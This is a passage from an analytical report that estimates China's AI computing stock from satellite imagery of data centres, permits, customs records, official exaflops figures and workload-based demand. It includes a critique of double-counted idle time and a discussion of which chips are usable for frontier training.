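Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same peak arithmetic. Each Nvidia GPU at Colossus 2 uses about 2.2 kilowatts of IT power, nearly 50% more than each Ascend chip at Horinger, but does about 3.5 times as much arithmetic. If Horinger used Colossus 2's chips, its 170 megawatts would power about 200,000 H100e.

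The figure for Colossus 2 is more reliable than the one for Horinger, where the ratio depends on assumptions about the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX's stock-market filing gives both the number of GPUs and their power, including a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s drawing 210 megawatts. Judging by Bayin Ulanqab and the later buildings at Horinger, Epoch AI's own pages differ by about 15% on how much power the 910C needs per H100e.

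Colossus 2 has also grown. Epoch AI now puts it at 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

More power won't necessarily close the gap. Epoch AI expects Horinger's power to roughly double to 351 megawatts in early 2028, but its computing capacity to grow by only about three-quarters, to 141,000 H100e. The last of the new buildings will reportedly use Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. On these figures, they need even more power per H100e than the 910C, although H100e doesn't account for the 950DT's better memory.

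### Sources of error

Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for Horinger. Part of that width comes from the cooling calculation, since the same cooling unit can remove up to twice as much heat, or half as much, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Horinger, that error alone gives a range of 58,000 to 113,000 H100e.

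Mistaking the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

Empty halls are harder to detect, since a few moving fans show that a building is operating but not how many racks are full. The 76% occupancy rate is for the wider development zone, so Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier. The estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100e if all three buildings were full, and fall to about 54,000 at 50% occupancy.

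Electricity use cannot simply replace the cooling count, because idle time and maintenance mean that AI data centres typically use only 60–80% of their capacity on average. Dividing Horinger's average consumption by the full power of each chip would therefore miss between a fifth and two-fifths of the chips.

The chip type matters most. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because they reveal little about the type and number of chips. The table shows what 170 megawatts could support with different hardware. The Nvidia rows use the server power figures from the estimate of smuggled chips, plus 14% for other IT equipment, and assume that the parts of a server other than its GPUs need as much power with H20s as with H100s.

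| Chips installed | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 149,000 | 22,000 |
| Ascend 910C, with some 910Bs | 113,000 | 81,000 |
| H100 | 115,000 | 115,000 |
| B200 | 83,000 | 188,000 |

Ascends are a safe assumption for a campus that Huawei built and owns. The chip type is less certain at Bayin Ulanqab, where the operator, VNET, provides data centres for other companies. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the site has Ascend 910Cs totalling 123,000 H100e and labels ByteDance as the possible owner. The buildings opened between July and December 2025, a few months after legal H20 sales stopped, so a company with H20s in storage could have installed them there. In that case, the same 221 megawatts would power H20s totalling only about 29,000 H100e.

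Ordinary servers can similarly make an estimate too high. Modern AI servers often use more than ten times as much power per rack as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye could exclude the North zone based on its cooling alone. But a building with dense cooling may still have a floor set aside for storage or conventional cloud services. Huawei's documents mention servers designed for training and running large models at Horinger, but don't give the share of the campus they fill. If ordinary servers used a fifth of the power, the estimate would drop to about 65,000 H100e.

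### Sites too small to find

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably below 100 megawatts. Some larger sites are also hard to measure, because Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors.

Small sites matter a great deal for Chinese developers. The cluster of 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs estimated for DeepSeek's V4-Pro would need only about 5 megawatts of IT power, 3% of what Horinger has. It could occupy part of an ordinary data centre without changing how the building looks from above. DeepSeek's whole fleet in May 2026, at about 20,000 H100e, would need 17 megawatts if it consisted of Blackwells, or 42 megawatts if it consisted of Ascend 910Cs, as much as Horinger's first building has.

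Failing to find a large DeepSeek data centre in satellite images is almost no evidence against the fleet estimates, but it would be evidence against claims of several hundred thousand GPUs at one site.

### What permits and company statements add

Documents can supply details that satellite images lack. In the United States, air quality permits list the number and size of a site's backup generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak power. Some permit applications also include blueprints and the owner's name. For one building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power, based on company reports, cooling, chips and other evidence. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

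Chinese documents are patchier but still useful. In September 2026, the local government announced that Huawei's fourth dense building at Horinger had passed a "completion acceptance filing". Epoch AI assumes that installing servers will take three more months, so it expects the building to start operating in late December, which would raise the site's capacity to about 104,000 H100e.

Company announcements also need checking against satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists examined data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee and found that official timelines did not always match the construction visible from space.

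### The 115,000 chips planned for the western deserts

Chinese tenders and investment approvals sometimes specify the exact chip planned for a project, which satellite images can't show. In July 2025, Bloomberg used such documents to identify 39 planned data centres, mostly in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, that would together use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* summarises Bloomberg's findings. About 80,500 of the GPUs were meant for one state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. The company Nyocor planned to install about 5,000 H100s in 625 servers, starting with 2,000 of the GPUs.

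Neither chip was legally on sale in China at the time, and Bloomberg found no evidence that the projects had obtained the GPUs. The Asia Business Daily presented the plan as a purchase in its headline, *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, but its article described the chips as scheduled for installation and questioned whether China could get them.

People familiar with US government investigations doubted that smugglers could supply more than 100,000 restricted chips, and two senior Biden administration officials put the total in China at about 25,000. Epoch AI later estimated that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, which makes the larger quantity seem more plausible. But those chips went to buyers across the country, and there is no evidence that a large share reached the desert.

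Satellite images could test part of the plan, because 80,500 H100s at the Yiwu site would need about 120 megawatts of IT power, and the cooling equipment for that load should be easy to see. A finished building with much less cooling would show that the project had shrunk or stalled. Enough cooling would be weaker evidence that the H100s were there, because the building could contain Ascends or be half empty. Bloomberg found construction under way near Yiwu, which shows that somebody was spending money on the site but not that the GPUs had arrived.

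Official figures for completed sites can be ambiguous too. According to Chinese government statements, one existing data centre in Xinjiang has a speed of 24,000 petaflops, or 24 million trillion operations per second. Tom's Hardware equates this to about 12,000 H100s, which is right if the figure refers to dense 8-bit arithmetic. The equivalent is about 24,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or about 6,000 if it is based on Nvidia's doubled 8-bit speed for sparse models. The figure also doesn't establish that the site uses H100s.

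A fleet estimate should count none of the planned 115,000 GPUs until there is evidence that they were delivered. Any that did arrive are probably already included in the national smuggling estimates.

### Finding the developer

Land records, permits and company announcements often name a building's owner but seldom its tenants. Epoch AI can name Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 because of public statements. For Horinger it can name only Huawei, which probably serves many customers there. Several developers could be renting parts of the site, and one could replace another without any visible change.

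An estimate of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's fleet therefore cannot include any of Horinger's 81,000 H100e without other evidence. Even the link between ByteDance and Bayin Ulanqab is too speculative to justify adding 123,000 H100e to ByteDance's total.

The method is more useful when another source has already named the developer. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan, who say DeepSeek is building a data centre for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. These chips would add about 80,000 H100e, at roughly half an H100e each, which is four times the fleet that Liang described in May. The cluster would also use half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so quick delivery looks unlikely.

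At the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes for Horinger's planned 950DT building, DeepSeek's site would need about 280 megawatts, far more than Horinger uses now. If analysts can locate DeepSeek's site, they could follow its construction and see when the cooling starts to run.

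## Adding up the national stock and checking it against demand

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies and institutions could use about 2.8 million H100e in spring 2026, with about 1.8 million in China and the rest rented abroad. Customs records and Chinese government figures roughly support the domestic figure. ChinaTalk's separate estimate from demand matches the 2.8 million total almost exactly, but the match is weak evidence because one assumption largely determines the result.

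### The four supply lines

The total adds the legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and foreign rentals that ChinaTalk estimated separately.

| Source of chips | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 463,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
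| Total | 1,749,000 | 2,845,000 | 4,815,000 |

ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, close to the sums of the four low values and the four high values. Adding them this way is right only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4.1 million. The median would also rise to about 3 million, because the smuggled and rented quantities could be far above their medians but not nearly as far below.

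Correcting single lines of ChinaTalk's estimate changes the total by less than that. Using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e instead of ChinaTalk's raises the total to about 3.05 million. Valuing Huawei's Ascend 910C at the 0.60 H100e that DeepSeek measured lowers the total by about 110,000. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have burnt out, but even leaving out every A100 and A800 in China would lower the total by only about 100,000.

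Newer reports both weaken and strengthen the case for large-scale smuggling. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that Nvidia now says it has found "substantially" all of the chips missing from the cloud company Megaspeed. If that is right, Epoch AI's estimate loses a large part of its evidence. But Grunewald also cites a report by The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China. That is about half of the chips Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The report relies on two unnamed people, and it is unclear how many of these chips belong to cases already on Epoch AI's list.

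### Counting workloads instead of chips

Nick Corvino, who wrote ChinaTalk's second article, started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and asked how many chips it would take. The two authors compared results only after they had finished. ChinaTalk gives his calculation in four steps:

1. Inference of every kind keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
2. Chips assigned to inference are busy 55% of the time, so there must be 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100e of them.
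3. Training needs another 128,000 H100e, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, so the national stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million.

The last step divides by 20%, which multiplies the answer by five. Corvino bases the 20% on conversations and on what other analysts commonly assume, and considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible.

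| Share of the whole fleet in use | National stock, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

He also thinks inference chips could be busy 40% to 70% of the time. Varying both assumptions widens the range to 1.6 to 7.2 million, which includes the whole supply-side interval. The demand estimate would therefore have been compatible with almost any supply figure ChinaTalk might have reached. Corvino acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

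The first step is uncertain too. Its largest item is 50,000 H100e for businesses that use AI models through a developer's API. Corvino started from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Together they used at least 290 trillion. If an H100 handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, that takes about 41,000 H100e running all year. He then put Chinese demand at 40% of the American total. This implies an American total of 125,000 H100e, two-thirds of which comes from his impression of how well OpenAI's competitors are doing.

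The estimate also assumes that a chip can handle far more tokens for casual users than for businesses. Corvino calculates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need about 1,000 H100e. At his rate for businesses, they would need about 15,600. Casual users may be getting answers from much smaller models, but a gap that large could noticeably change the total.

Another 30,000 H100e goes to recommendation systems, many of which run on specialised chips that nobody would use to train a language model. Corvino is least confident in the 45,000 he allows for surveillance, military and industrial systems, since these leave little public evidence.

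### Idle time, counted twice

The calculation adjusts the training pool for idle time twice. To size the pool, Corvino increased DeepSeek's disclosed figure for V3, 2.788 million GPU-hours, by half. He then allowed for several large runs a year at each of five big companies, and smaller amounts for ten mid-sized developers, five state and military bodies, and makers of video, image and driving models. The total is about 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 71 runs of V3's adjusted size.

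Corvino assumed that training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, which gives 2,336 useful hours per chip. Dividing 298 million chip-hours by 2,336 gives the pool of 128,000 chips. That figure already allows for each chip standing idle for eight months a year. But one of his reasons for the 20% in the last step is that training hardware is "sitting idle between runs", so he counts the same idle time twice.

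Inference has the same problem. The 55% already accounts for chips that sit idle on quiet nights or are kept spare for busy periods, and the last step, which counts the whole fleet, treats them as idle again.

If 20% is the share of the fleet in use at a given moment, Corvino should have divided only the computing power in use by 20%. Spread over a full year, 298 million H100e-hours come to about 34,000 H100e. Adding the 237,000 for inference gives 271,000, and dividing by 20% gives a national stock of 1.4 million, half the published figure. His range of 10% to 30% gives 2.7 million to 0.9 million. The published 2.8 million would require a share just under 10%, slightly below his range.

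The 20% could instead be the share of purchased chips that are installed and in regular use. That would avoid the double counting, but then four-fifths of China's chips would have been in transit, in reserve or waiting for a data centre.

Chinese officials worry about unused capacity. According to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), He Baohong, chief engineer of the government research institute CAICT, said in September 2026 that policy attention had shifted from building computing facilities to whether businesses could find and use them. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a study of AI computing services, attributes the problem to incompatible hardware, slow networks and a mismatch between supply and demand. This evidence doesn't establish whether 10%, 20% or 50% of capacity is in use.

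The share of chips in use has probably risen since early 2026. China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026) reports a finding by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur that AI agents have caused an exponential surge in token use. Corvino calculates that if inference grew fivefold in 2026 and the share in use stayed at 20%, China would need about 11 million H100e by the end of the year. Chinese companies could not have acquired nearly that many chips, so they would have had to put idle ones to work, make each chip handle more tokens, or turn customers away.

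### What customs records show

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China made itself. It based these estimates on customs records and domestic production.

Epoch AI put the world total at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and 10% of that is 2 million. This fits its smuggling study, which describes 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's total.

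An earlier Epoch AI figure looks like a contradiction. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. That figure covered Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but left out smuggled ones, which Epoch AI added to its data at the end of the month. ChinaTalk's counts show how the two figures fit together:

| Chips counted | H100e | Share of 20 million |
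|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's Ascends | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus smuggled chips (Epoch AI's median) | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus other Chinese makers | 2.03 million | 10% |

The smuggling study and the customs database agree, but they are not fully independent, because Juniewicz wrote the study and helped build the database. Counts based on customs data can also leave out mislabelled AI servers and include ordinary servers by mistake.

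The date of an estimate matters as much as its method, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the world total had reached 30 million H100e by mid-2026, for example, a 10% share would put 3 million in China instead of 2 million.

None of these shares include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding ChinaTalk's figure of one million rented H100e raises the Chinese share of the 20 million from about 10% to about 15%.

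### Converting the official exaflops

The Chinese government publishes its own total for "intelligent computing power", in exaflops (EFLOPS). One exaflop is a million trillion operations per second. The latest figure is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to an industry ministry official cited by Zhou and Zhao (2026) in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*.

The conversion depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A report published by the National Bureau of Statistics gives the June 2026 total for 16-bit numbers, and CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) uses the same precision for June 2025. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one exaflop equals about 1,011 H100s. The December 2025 figure in the table has no stated precision. It comes from a government speech that a reader quoted in a comment on ChinaTalk's article.

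| Date | EFLOPS | H100e at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 | 9.9 million |

Treating these as 8-bit speeds would halve the estimated number of H100e. The estimate would also halve if data centres had reported Nvidia's doubled speeds for sparse models, which can't be ruled out because the government doesn't publish how it collects the data.

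The official September total of 2.6 million presumably covers only data centres in China, so the right comparison is with ChinaTalk's total without rentals, which was 1.8 million in the spring, rather than the 2.8 million that includes them. Adding half of Huawei's estimated 2026 output and the H200s that arrived brings the total without rentals to about 2.3 million by September. With Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate and a generous allowance for smuggling in 2026, it reaches about 3.1 million. The official figure falls between these two estimates.

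The totals may also cover different chips. Chinese statistics put ordinary servers in a separate class called general computing, so those servers shouldn't inflate the figure for intelligent computing, but that figure may include older and smaller AI chips that ChinaTalk left out. ChinaTalk counts every sale of the chips it covers, while a data centre would have no reason to report chips that had failed or hadn't been installed.

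The official growth rate is a less credible measure of new chips. Between June and December 2025, the total rose by about 800,000 H100 equivalents. Legal imports had nearly stopped by then, and Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei and for smuggling add up to only about a million H100 equivalents for the whole year. Data centres may have been installing H20s they had bought earlier, or the government may have started counting sites it had missed. The industry ministry announced in September 2026 that it had coordinated the monitoring of computing power nationwide, so its coverage has probably been improving.

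Taken together, the estimates support a stock of about 2 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025, give or take half a million. The number of rented chips is much less certain, because it can't be checked against customs records, ownership data or official totals.

Those rentals and the smuggled chips account for 52% of the computing power available to Chinese companies in ChinaTalk's estimate, and almost half in Grunewald's estimate for November 2026. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a forecast by the research firm Rhodium Group, implies a similar share. It estimates that in 2027 the United States will have six times the computing power available to Chinese firms, or 12 times if Washington strictly enforces its rules on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Those measures would therefore roughly halve the Chinese total. The three estimates probably share many of the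 same sources, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### Why the total doesn't give a laboratory's fleet

The national stock is about 140 times the 20,000 H100e that Liang Wenfeng reportedly said DeepSeek had. An average per developer would be meaningless, because a few large companies control much of the total. IFP's *The H20 Problem* names ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the buyers of 1.3 million H20s that were on order at one point, close to the number Nvidia ever sold in China. If Oracle completes ByteDance's largest cluster in Southeast Asia, it alone would equal more than a fifth of ChinaTalk's total.

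Smaller developers can rent from these companies. Worldwide, most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). But the owners also compete with the developers who rent from them. Alibaba, for example, has to divide its GPUs among its Qwen models, its online shops and its cloud customers, and it doesn't publish the split.

Corvino estimates that 77% of the chips assigned to a task run inference for users and 23% train models. If the training chips were divided evenly among the 20 developers and state bodies on his list, each would have only about 6,400 H100e, slightly more than the best estimate for the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

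Finally, much of the stock is poorly suited to a large training run. The table divides ChinaTalk's total by type of chip.

| Part of the stock | H100e | Use for large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | Good, but new US rules may end many rentals |
| Smuggled, mostly Hopper and Blackwell | 452,000 | Good, if enough reach one site |
| H800 | 116,000 | Good, but ageing |
| Ascend 910C | 499,000 | Possible, but few leading models are known to have used it |
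| H20 and AMD MI308X | 245,000 | Slow; better for generating text |
| A100, A800 and AMD MI250X | 101,000 | Mostly too old |
| Other Chinese-made chips | 405,000 | Mostly suited to inference |

The first three rows total about 1.6 million H100e, of which only 568,000 is in China. The amount usable for frontier training will shrink as the chips age. IFP finds that developers have used each generation of chips for frontier training for about four years. The H800 went on sale in 2023, so if that pattern holds, developers will stop using it for frontier training around 2027.

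The rows overlap somewhat. IFP reports that Tencent installed H20s in a facility it used to train a large model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are increasingly common for inference and that developers are starting to train some models on them too.

### Which shortage comes first

A developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot probably runs short of fast chips at a single site well before it runs short of chips for serving users. It can serve users from several data centres, using H20s or Ascends that it can buy or rent in China. But a large training run needs thousands of fast, well-connected chips in one place for months, and researchers want the same chips for experiments.

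China has enough fast chips for the training runs of recent models. The clusters estimated for five of them add up to 15,000 to 23,000 H100e, only 3–4% of the country's fast chips. Much larger runs would be harder to supply. Liang said that training a model as large as the world's largest would take 50,000 GB300s, or about 125,000 H100e. That is less than 5% of the national stock and 22% of the fast chips, but about six times DeepSeek's whole fleet. The government might assemble such a cluster if it could direct every owner, but a start-up would have to buy the chips on the grey market or rent them from a competitor.

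Liang had a reason to stress this shortage to investors, but Corvino reached a similar conclusion from the workloads, that China may have ample capacity for inference while a lack of its best chips slows the training of new models. This could change if agents keep multiplying the tokens each user needs, because a developer with a popular service might have to move fast chips from research to keep the service running.

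ByteDance and Tencent have more chips, but much of their best hardware is abroad. If BIS licensed none of the large overseas clusters after the grace period ends in February 2027 and every provider complied, the supply of fast chips available to Chinese developers would fall by almost two-thirds, from 1.6 million H100e to just over 568,000. The big companies would then compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot for the same chips inside China.

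More chips would not remove every obstacle. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also points to immature software for Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's output.
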